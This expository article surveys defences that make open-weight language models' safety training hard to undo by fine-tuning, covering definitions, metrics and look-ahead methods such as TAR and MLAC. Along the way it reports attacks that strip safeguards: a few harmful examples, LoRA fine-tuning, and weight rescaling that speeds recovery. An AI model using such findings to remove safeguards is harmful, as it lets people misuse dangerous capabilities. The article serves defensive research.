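# Fine-tuning-resistance losses: training a model so that its safety is hard to undo

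## Why safety training comes off, and what a resistance term adds

A fine-tuning-resistance loss is a term added to a language model's training objective to keep later retraining from removing the model's safety. Developers apply it before they release a model. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and retrain them however they like. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes use training to remove dangerous knowledge, but a short round of further training can often reverse both.

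### Gradient descent and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model often used in this research, has about eight billion of them. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. We can picture $\theta$ as a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Two models are close together in this space when their weights differ only slightly.

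Training needs a measure of error, which is called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, the usual loss is $-\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$, averaged over the training examples. It is near zero when the model gives the desired answer a probability near one, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights the other way:

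$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A small step lowers the loss by about $\eta\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$, so progress depends on the learning rate and on how steep the loss is at the current point. A step overshoots if it is too large for the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch.

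A model is first trained on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training from the resulting weights, using a much smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the target answers as probable as possible under the weights $\theta + \Delta\theta$. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The arithmetic is the same whether the target answers are helpful or harmful.

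### What safety training leaves in place

Most developers make a model safe by refusal training. *GradShield* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer and discourages unsafe ones. Unlearning instead aims to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer assembles a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes one common version, in which training pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set toward random vectors while preserving performance on the retain set.

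Both methods start from a model that already has the dangerous ability and try to disturb everything else as little as possible, so it is not surprising that the result lies near an unsafe model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusal training mostly acts near the output, teaching the model to map its internal representation of harmful content to a refusal without removing that representation. They fine-tuned safe models on harmless data until the refusals collapsed. A signal favouring refusal still built up through the layers, but a signal favouring compliance now overtook it. After a small fine-tune, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals completely.

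They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which recovered 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations almost entirely determine the next word, whatever caused the damage in earlier layers. The quick recovery is better evidence that little had been erased.

*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, directly measures how far unlearning moves a model's weights, though only in small image classifiers. The researchers chose these because it was practical to retrain one from scratch without the forget set and use it as the standard. They picked unusual images to forget, on which the retrained model scored about 50%. Several unlearning methods reached roughly the same score. But when the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set alone, accuracy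 on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy did not change. The methods that moved the weights least from their original values were the easiest to reverse. Methods that moved them further held up better, but tended to have the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

### How little retraining it takes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful test requests whose responses received the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%. The ten-example run on Llama-2 took five gradient steps. Its optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the unsafe model's weights must have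 been close to the original weights.

Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. One epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for Llama-2.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones behave similarly. In the largest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, five of them with some added defence. For each model and attack, they searched over training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. They could bring every model above 0.74. Preliminary runs on two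 larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, ended at 0.88 and 0.93.

The evidence on harmless fine-tuning is more mixed. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary examples and saw compliance with harmful requests rise from 6% to 75%. They saw a similar rise with Qwen2.5-7B, and with examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers nine languages and three more recent model families, reports up to a fourfold rise in some settings.

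Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), however, blame much of the damage on poor training settings in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. With gentler updates, they cut unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. They argue that large, noisy steps move the model out of a "safety basin", a region of weight space around the released model in which the model still refuses unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on a different set of harmless instructions produced almost no unsafe answers even without the gentler updates.

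These findings conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues did full fine-tuning at a learning rate that Kim and colleagues give as an example of a high one. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 69% to 55%, which suggests that the settings were harsh. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left compliance at only 2%, although 5,000 examples raised it to 45%. So a careful user can avoid much of the accidental damage, at least in a short fine-tune. This doesn't help against an attacker, who has no reason to choose gentle settings.

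### The general form of the defence

Ordinary safety training asks only how the model behaves at the released weights $\theta$. An attacker will end up somewhere else, at $\theta + \Delta\theta$, and the ordinary loss is silent about what the model does there. A resistance term is an attempt to train for that other place as well. In its general form the defender's loss is

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta)$$

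where $L_s$ is the safety loss, $L_c$ the capability loss and $R$ the resistance term. The number $\lambda$ sets how much resistance counts against the other two aims.

Each part of the loss needs its own data. For refusal training, $L_s$ needs dangerous prompts paired with refusals. $L_c$ needs the retain set, because without it training could lower the rest of the loss by wrecking the model. $R$ usually needs unsafe examples, either dangerous prompts paired with answers that comply or texts that contain the dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants to block harmful fine-tuning therefore usually has to collect some of the material an attacker would use, and hope that it resembles what real attackers will use. A few methods need less. Vaccine, for instance, trains the model to keep giving refusals while its internal activations are disturbed.

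Most of these terms act on the harmful loss $L_h$, the model's prediction error on unsafe examples, which the attacker is trying to lower. The defender wants $L_h$ to stay high after the attacker's steps, or wants those steps to ruin something the attacker needs. Making $L_h$ very high before release isn't enough, because a high loss with a steep slope comes down quickly, and the fall per step grows with the square of the gradient.

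### The defender moves first

A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service can still screen customers' data or mix refusals into their training. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers from 92% to 23%. OpenAI's own screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses these measures, along with the ability to monitor users and filter answers. Hossain and colleagues conclude that only defences built into the model before release suit open weights. The defender acts once and cannot revise the model on anyone else's computer. The attacker then inspects the released weights and chooses the training data, objective, settings and length of training. A failed attempt wastes little besides computing time, since the attacker can start again from the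 original copy.

A defender can train for longer too, and can rehearse longer attacks, but the attacker chooses the length of the real attack afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *A Few Steps Further* that a durable defence cannot rely on out-training the attacker and has to hold at attack budgets larger than any used to build or test it.

### Fifteen defences in four templates

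The same paper surveys fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorts them by their intended effect on an attack. An attacker needs a model that is harmful and still capable. Twelve of the fifteen target the first condition by trying to stop harmful fine-tuning from working, an approach Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three, called self-destruction methods, let the harmful loss fall but are meant to make the capability loss rise with it, so that the attacker's model answers all requests badly, including dangerous ones.

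The survey's second classification concerns the mathematics, and here it finds four templates:

- A robust-basin loss trains the model to stay safe under the worst small disturbance $\delta$ to its weights or activations, within a set limit $\Delta$.
- An information-removal loss raises the harmful loss and strips usable structure from the features, the internal activations that the model computes for unsafe examples.
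- A look-ahead loss runs a simulated attack during training and penalises the model $\theta'$ that comes out of it for lacking some property the defender wants.
- A coupling loss ties harmful learning to damage directly, so that a step that lowers the harmful loss tends to raise the loss on ordinary tasks.

| Template | What the defender adds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
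| Information removal | $-\beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Look-ahead | $\lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the sum of the safety and capability losses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients like $\lambda$. The robust-basin template differs slightly from the general form because the worst-case loss replaces the ordinary one. LoX extends the weight change that safety training produced further along its main directions, without using a loss. This is supposed to reach the same sort of flat region without more training.

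The two classifications overlap only partly. Robust-basin and information-removal losses are all anchoring methods, and coupling losses are all self-destruction methods, but a look-ahead loss can be either, depending on how the defender wants the model to behave after the simulated attack. Booster trains the model so that the attack lowers the harmful loss as little as possible, while CTRAP trains it to stop working on ordinary conversation after the attack.

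Some placements are debatable. The survey's tables group AntiDote, which trains against LoRA patches produced by a second network, with the robust-basin losses, but the text discusses it with the look-ahead methods. The sorting also reflects what each method's inventors intended, which may not match what the method does to a model under attack. For example, many accounts of anchoring place the released model on a plateau where the harmful loss is nearly flat, but Zloczower and colleagues call this one possible mechanism, which nobody has established for every method in the group.

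Their main argument, which depends less on such details, is that every template makes limited assumptions about the attacker, whether about the size of a disturbance, the length of a simulated attack or the features the model had when the defender trained it. After release, nothing keeps changes to the weights within those assumptions. When they applied six of the fifteen defences to each of four open-weight models and then trained the resulting models on harmful data, harmfulness rose in every run, though the size of the rise varied enormously.

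## What counts as resisting fine-tuning

Harmfulness rose in every run of that test, but a rise alone does not show that a defence failed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A practical defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Resistance is therefore a matter of degree, so a claim of resistance means little unless it specifies which attacks were tested and the attacker's budget.

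### Definitions

Let $S$ be a measure of safety and $C$ a measure of usefulness. A released model $\theta$ resists a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ up to a budget $B$ if

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A},\ \text{cost}(a) \le B} S(a(\theta)) \ge s \quad \text{and} \quad C(\theta) \ge c$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model that attack $a$ produces. The first condition requires safety to be at least $s$ after the worst attack in the set. The second requires the model's usefulness to be at least $c$ before any attack. The defender has to choose $s$, $c$ and the unit of cost.

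Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) use a definition close to this form in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced the look-ahead method TAR. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if safety stays high after a broad range of strong attacks, and they also want the released model to keep its capabilities. Their attacker can change the weights freely but has limited computing power, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could train an unprotected model instead.

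For dangerous knowledge, the safety measure is the error rate on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that uses related knowledge as a proxy for knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing answers 25% of the questions correctly. For refusals, the measure is how often the attacked model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

In their 2024 study, Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. This covers more than fine-tuning, since an attacker can also delete parts of a network. It is less precise about how much resistance is required, because "significantly harder" needs a comparison, presumably with ordinary safety training. The two definitions can give different results. If a defence raises the number of steps an attack needs from ten to 400,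 the safeguard is much more durable, but the model still fails a test that allows 500 steps.

### The immunization conditions

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues set out four conditions for resisting fine-tuning in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), before most current methods existed. In their notation, $M$ is the original model, $M^*$ is the defended one, and a subscript gives the number of later fine-tuning steps. The function $f$ measures harmfulness, $g$ measures usefulness, and $\phi$ is the most harmfulness the defender will accept.

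| Condition | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmful fine-tuning does not push harmfulness past the threshold | $f(M^*_t) \le \phi$ for every $t$ (strong), or for every $t$ up to some $T$ (weak) |
| Stability | The defended model is about as useful as the original | $g(M^*_0) \approx g(M_0)$ on reference data |
| Generalization | Resistance extends to harmful data that the defender did not use | The resistance condition, on a separate harmful dataset |
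| Trainability | Harmless fine-tuning works about as well and as fast as before | $g(M^*_{t_1}) \approx g(M_{t_2})$ on a harmless task, with $t_1$ close to $t_2$ |

Strong resistance would hold against an attacker with unlimited steps, and the authors think only a theoretical argument could establish it. If Casper and colleagues are right, no practical method will achieve strong resistance, and realistic claims are about weak resistance, where the defender tries to push $T$ beyond the attacker's budget.

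The choice of the threshold $\phi$ matters as much as the choice of $T$. A strict defender sets $\phi$ to the harmfulness of the original safe model before any attack. A more lenient defender requires only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues accept the lenient threshold as a research goal for difficult datasets, but they would not call a method that meets only that threshold a defence.

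Generalization can be tested within a domain or across domains. In the easier, within-domain test, the defender builds the defence from some toxic texts and the attacker trains on others. In the harder, cross-domain test, the defender might use toxic text and the attacker harmful questions and answers. A test of intermediate difficulty leaves one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's data and uses that category for the attack.

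Trainability is optional in this scheme, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected against harmful retraining. Its authors still want it, because harmless fine-tuning is so useful that people deprived of it would look for ways to undo the defence. Later definitions tend to require trainability. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines the goal as making fine-tuning difficult on a harmful task but not on others, while keeping the model good at its original task. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, also want the model to remain adaptable to harmless tasks.

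### Accidents, attacks and access

Qi and colleagues treat accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning as a problem of average-case safety, which concerns how often an ordinary user ends up with a less safe model. They treat deliberate attack as a problem of worst-case security, because an attacker needs only one method that works. A defence can do well on the first problem and badly on the second. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut the StrongREJECT score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but none of the defences in that experiment kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

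The attacker's access matters too, because the provider of a hosted service runs the training itself. Nguyen and colleagues therefore test hosted services by mixing harmful examples into ordinary customer data, and test open weights by training on harmful data alone with varied training settings.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter even when access to the model is the same. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a method that provably slows training for people who are not trying to get around it. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original training speed by enlarging the model.

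Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders follow the example of manufacturers of safes. A TL-15 rating from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could likewise specify an attacker, a list of tools and a time limit, as long as the testers search the listed tools thoroughly.

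Whether a defense counts as resistant can depend on which attacks are considered. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke TAR. Qi and colleagues count this as a security failure if LoRA is among the attacker's tools. LoRA is common and takes little compute, so it is hard to see why an attacker would leave it out.

The comparison with safes makes models look more secure than they are in one respect. Fifteen minutes is a long time for a burglar who might be caught, but an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights works in private and can share the result. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A useful rating for a model would need a much longer time limit, or a limit on something scarcer than computing time. That could be dangerous training data, though Casper and colleagues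 consider it unclear how much the need to obtain it would hinder attackers.

### Measures of resistance

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing power and effort among the candidates. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, because the amount of data per step varies. An attack of 500 steps processes 4,000 examples if each step uses eight, and 32,000 if each uses 64. A step count also leaves out the attacker's failed attempts.

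The simplest measure is safety after a fixed number of fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa and colleagues use 500 by default and average the results over as many as 26 attacks. Qi and colleagues object to the averaging. In the version they examined, 20 of 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing, and two restored it to 65%, the average would be below 28%. That would look like a success even though the attacker had two methods that worked. An average makes sense for measuring accidental damage, provided the mix of runs resembles what ordinary users do.

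Another approach is to fix the harm and count the steps needed to reach it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the hitting time of an attack $a$ as

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; a) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L_h(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps and $L_h$ is the harmful loss on the attacker's data. The expectation averages over random features of the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to $\epsilon$, the hitting time is infinite. For a set of attacks, the number that matters is the smallest hitting time in the set. A guarantee of resistance is a lower bound on that number, and it has to hold for every attack in the set.

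This avoids an arbitrary stopping point, but the count depends on what the attacker does before training starts. The same researchers removed an ability from a very small language model, then rescaled some of its weights in a way that left every output unchanged. In a single paired comparison, recovering the ability took 25 steps with the rescaling and 280 without it. They count only the steps after such preparation, so a measure of the attacker's total effort has to include the preparation too.

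Hossain and colleagues instead report the worst result from 40 combinations of settings for each attack, subject to their one-tenth limit on lost ability. Without this limit, the search can select a badly damaged model. When they dropped it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%, so its compliant answers were probably of little use.

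However, the limit is measured from the released model, which the defence may already have damaged. In their tests, the model defended with TAR scored about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. A worst-case score therefore needs to be reported alongside the damage done by the defence itself.

All of these measures can ignore what happens on the way to the end of the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They multiply safety by capability at each point and integrate over the whole attack:

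$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

The name stands for tamper resistance integral. Each model is evaluated every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying safety by capability before integrating prevents a model from scoring high by being safe at one time and capable at another. The reported scores lie between 0 and 1, so the integral is evidently divided by the length of the attack.

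Suppose two hypothetical models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout fine-tuning. Safety falls from 0.75 to 0.3 in both, at step 400 in the first and at step 50 in the second. Both get the same scores at step 500, but the integral of safety times capability, divided by the 500 steps, is about 0.40 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

The difference may not matter much to an attacker, who keeps only the final model and needs little compute to run 350 more steps. The integral also reflects both resistance and what the model knew before fine-tuning. A model that never learned much dangerous biology starts with a high safety score, even if it is easy to teach. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, had the highest of the eleven scores, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data may explain this.

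### Hard cases

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a defender could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. An attacker would then have to retrain the model from scratch, which the attack budget doesn't allow. The minimum requirement for usefulness and the stability condition both rule out this defense. The integral does not reliably exclude it, because if every test question had four options, a model that guessed at random would score $0.75 \times 0.25$, or about 0.19, which is higher than TAR's score of 0.145.

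TAR's high safety score may also come partly from the model collapsing under attack. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the attack, but its capability averaged only 0.144. That safety score means the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far fewer than it would by guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Dahlgren and Muhamed count the low capability against TAR because they want a resistant model to keep its general abilities during the attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues also prefer immunization to self-destruction, partly because some defenders may need the model to keep working after harmful training.

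For open weights, it seems better to count a collapse as resistance, because the attacker is left without a usable model. This applies only if the model was useful before the attack and no attack within the budget avoids the collapse. Hosted services are different, because a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples could end up with a ruined model.

A model that nobody can train on anything also satisfies the opening definition and fails only the optional fourth condition. Rosati and colleagues produced a model close to this in their own demonstration. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to give refusals while raising its loss on harmful text, then attacked it with harmful fine-tuning. After 75 steps, its harmfulness rating was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. Its loss on ordinary text stayed about the same, but it could not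 learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records.

By step 50 of the attack, a sample answer was a string of disconnected words, so the low rating partly reflects the model's loss of coherence. The authors did not think the result showed even weak resistance, because the attack was short and covered few settings.

A model that never had the dangerous knowledge has no safeguard to remove, but an attacker can still try to teach it, and the immunization conditions cover new harmful abilities as well as old ones. What the model lacks at release does not determine how long that teaching would take. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues construct a tiny model that has to predict $Y = X$, where $X$ is either $-1$ or $+1$. Its prediction is $aX$, and the defender releases it with $a = 0$, so its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$,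 whose slope at zero is $-1$, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes every prediction correct. Real language models are far more complicated, but the example rules out any general guarantee of resistance based only on what a model knows at release.

The last case is a model that resists four attacks in five. Qi and colleagues repeated attacks with five random orderings of the data and found that the best run could succeed where a single published run had failed. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.2, an attacker needs five attempts on average, and ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The defence has multiplied the expected compute for a successful attack by five, but the total may still be very low.

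The hitting time can miss this because it depends on the average loss. If four runs in five keep the loss high, the average may never reach $\epsilon$, which makes the hitting time infinite even though the attacker soon has a working model. Treating "run it ten times and keep the best" as a single attack that uses ten times the compute fixes this. A defence that works four times in five still offers real protection to a user who fine-tunes once on harmless data.

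## Losses that simulate the attack during training

Look-ahead losses simulate an attack while the defender trains the model. MLAC, the oldest of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, works this way. Later methods differ from MLAC mainly in the length of the simulated attack and in how the defender scores the result.

### The nested loop

The defender trains in two loops, one inside the other. Each pass of the outer loop changes the model that the defender will eventually release, and it has four steps:

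1. The defender copies the current weights $\theta$.
2. In the inner loop, the defender fine-tunes the copy on unsafe examples for $K$ steps, as an attacker would. Starting from $\theta_0 = \theta$, each step is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_h(\theta_k)$.
3. The defender measures how well the attack worked, using unsafe examples that the inner loop did not train on. The score is $R(\theta_K)$, and a high value means a successful attack. The simplest choice is $R = -L_h$.
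4. The defender throws the copy away and moves the original weights in the direction that lowers $R(\theta_K)$, while also keeping the loss on the retain set low.

Tamirisa and colleagues set aside a fifth of their unsafe data for the third step, because in earlier work this kind of training did worse when the attack and the measurement shared examples.

The idea comes from meta-learning, particularly model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). MAML searches for starting weights that a few steps of fine-tuning can turn into a good model for any of several tasks. The defender instead wants weights that are a bad starting point for one kind of task. Ordinary meta-learning is meant to give good results after as few steps as possible, but a defender benefits from simulating as many steps as the computing budget allows.

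### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, is enough to show what a look-ahead term can detect. Let its harmful loss be

$$L_h(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - uv)^2$$

so that the attacker wants $uv$ to equal 1. Compare a steep start at $(0, 2)$ with a flat start at $(0, 0.1)$. Since $uv = 0$ at both, both have a harmful loss of 0.5, and no test of the model's behaviour before the attack could tell them apart. Their slopes differ, though. The gradient is $(-2, 0)$ at the steep start and $(-0.1, 0)$ at the flat one.

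With a learning rate of 0.1, one step from the steep start reaches $(0.2, 2)$, where the loss is 0.18. One step from the flat start reaches $(0.01, 0.1)$, where the loss is still 0.499. A defender who simulates one step therefore sees the loss fall by 0.32 from the steep start and by 0.001 from the flat start, and will move the model towards the flat start.

The flat start only delays the attacker. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so at first each step increases $u + v$ by almost 10%, and the attack speeds up. The loss is 0.48 after ten steps, 0.40 after twenty, and below 0.18 at step 29.

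A longer simulation would reveal this and push $v$ lower, but dividing $v$ by ten adds only about 24 steps to the attack. The attacker can also raise the learning rate. At a rate of 1, the flat start falls below 0.18 in four steps. Gradient descent would never move from $(0, 0)$, where the slope is exactly zero, but almost any small disturbance to the weights would start the same growth.

### Differentiating through the attack

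The fourth step of the loop is the expensive one. The score depends on the attacked weights $\theta_K$, which depend on the original weights $\theta$ through every step of the inner loop. By the chain rule, the gradient that the defender needs is

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla R(\theta_K)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_k$ is the Hessian (the table of second derivatives) of the harmful loss at $\theta_k$. It records how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves. For a model with eight billion weights, one Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. Software can compute the product without writing out the Hessians, but it has to store intermediate results from all $K$ steps and work back through them.

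First-order meta-learning avoids this by replacing every bracket with the identity:

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta_K) \approx \nabla R(\theta_K)$$

The defender computes an ordinary gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original. This amounts to assuming that the attack would have moved the weights by the same amount, $\theta_K - \theta$, from any nearby starting point. Tamirisa and colleagues use this shortcut in TAR.

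The assumption discards some information about how the starting point affects the attack, which is what the defender wants to know. In the two-weight model, at the steep start, the exact gradient of the harmful loss after one attack step is $(-0.73, -0.24)$, while the first-order version is $(-1.2, -0.12)$. With either gradient, a defender who wants to raise that loss will lower both weights. But lowering $u$ only raises the harmful loss at release and leaves the slope steep, whereas lowering $v$ flattens the slope. The first-order version overstates the benefit of lowering $u$ and captures only half the benefit of lowering $v$.

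*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a bound on the error. Suppose the defender simulates $K$ steps and the real attacker takes $T$, with $K \le T$ and the same data and learning rate. When the learning rate is small, the error relative to the size of the true gradient is at most about

$$\eta\,\big(M_h T + M_s G\,(T - K)\big)$$

where $M_h$ and $M_s$ limit the curvature of the harmful loss and the safety loss, and $G$ limits how much steeper the harmful loss can be than the safety loss during the later part of the attack. Simulating longer attacks shrinks the second part, which disappears when $K = T$. The first part remains, and it grows with the length of the real attack even if the simulation matches that attack exactly. An error below 1 guarantees that a small enough step by the defender will help, so for long attacks the bound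 may promise nothing.

### From a text classifier to image models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They aimed to train a model that gives an attacker no advantage over starting from random weights, a goal they called task blocking.

They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model for classifying text, using professional biographies. The model had to stay good at predicting a person's profession and become hard to fine-tune for predicting gender. At first the gender task was too easy to be a useful test, because a model with random weights reached over 90% accuracy after training on ten biographies. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pretraining would give an attacker a real advantage.

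MLAC's simulated attacker improves during the defender's training. Each attack adds an output layer for the harmful task, and the outer loop adjusts that layer's starting weights and the attack's learning rate to strengthen the attack. When there are only two possible answers, a model can get a very high loss by always choosing the wrong one, but an attacker could undo this by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore fitted the best simple correction to the model's outputs before scoring the attack, which modestly improved the blocking.

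The real attackers each got 50 trials to find good training settings, and the researchers repeated the search on six samples of data. The blocked model learned to predict gender about as poorly as a model with random weights, whatever the number of examples. A version with no inner loop, which only removed gender information from the released model's features, did not noticeably hinder fine-tuning. Simulating 16 steps was enough to make the blocking nearly complete, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000.

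That is strong evidence that simulating the attack helps, but the model was tiny and the attackers had little data. Henderson and colleagues left open what would happen if the attacker had plenty of data and only wanted to save computing time.

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, took the approach to text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description. They wrote the problem as two nested optimisations:

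$$\max_{\theta}\ L_h(\theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} L_h(\theta, \phi)$$

The attacker trains $\phi$, which may be part of the model or a set of added LoRA matrices, and the defender chooses $\theta$ so that even the best $\phi$ does badly. Training $\phi$ to completion on every pass would take too much compute, so the inner loop takes a single step. Each pass starts from the $\phi$ that the previous one produced, so the simulated attack gets stronger over the whole run. When Zheng and Yeh reset $\phi$ on every pass instead, the protection failed.

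The IMMA experiments started from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, from which another method had erased one type of object, such as parachutes or churches. Three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning raised the share of generated images that a classifier recognised as the erased object from 1.3% to 45.5%, averaged over ten objects. With IMMA, the share reached only 2.2%. But the share for the other nine objects, which the defender wanted to keep, fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

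IMMA's protection was weaker against DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model a new object from a few photographs. For two of the ten objects tested, the fine-tuned model reproduced the object more faithfully with IMMA than without it.

### Choosing what to maximise

With the simplest score, $R = -L_h$, the defender tries to make the harmful loss after the attack as large as possible. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang et al., 2024) showed why this makes the defender's training unstable. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the raw score of class $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This gradient shrinks as the model improves in ordinary training, but the defender is maximizing the loss, so the gradient grows as the defence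 succeeds and training easily diverges.

Their replacement is inverse cross-entropy, where the defender minimises $-\log(1 - p)$ and $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's raw score is $p$, which goes to zero as the defence succeeds. Another option trains the model to give all $C$ classes the same probability. Its gradient for class $i$, $p_i - 1/C$, vanishes once the model does so. This version needs no labels, but it blocks every way of classifying the restricted images. A defender who wanted to stop a model from guessing people's race from photographs but allow other uses of the same photographs would need inverse cross-entropy.

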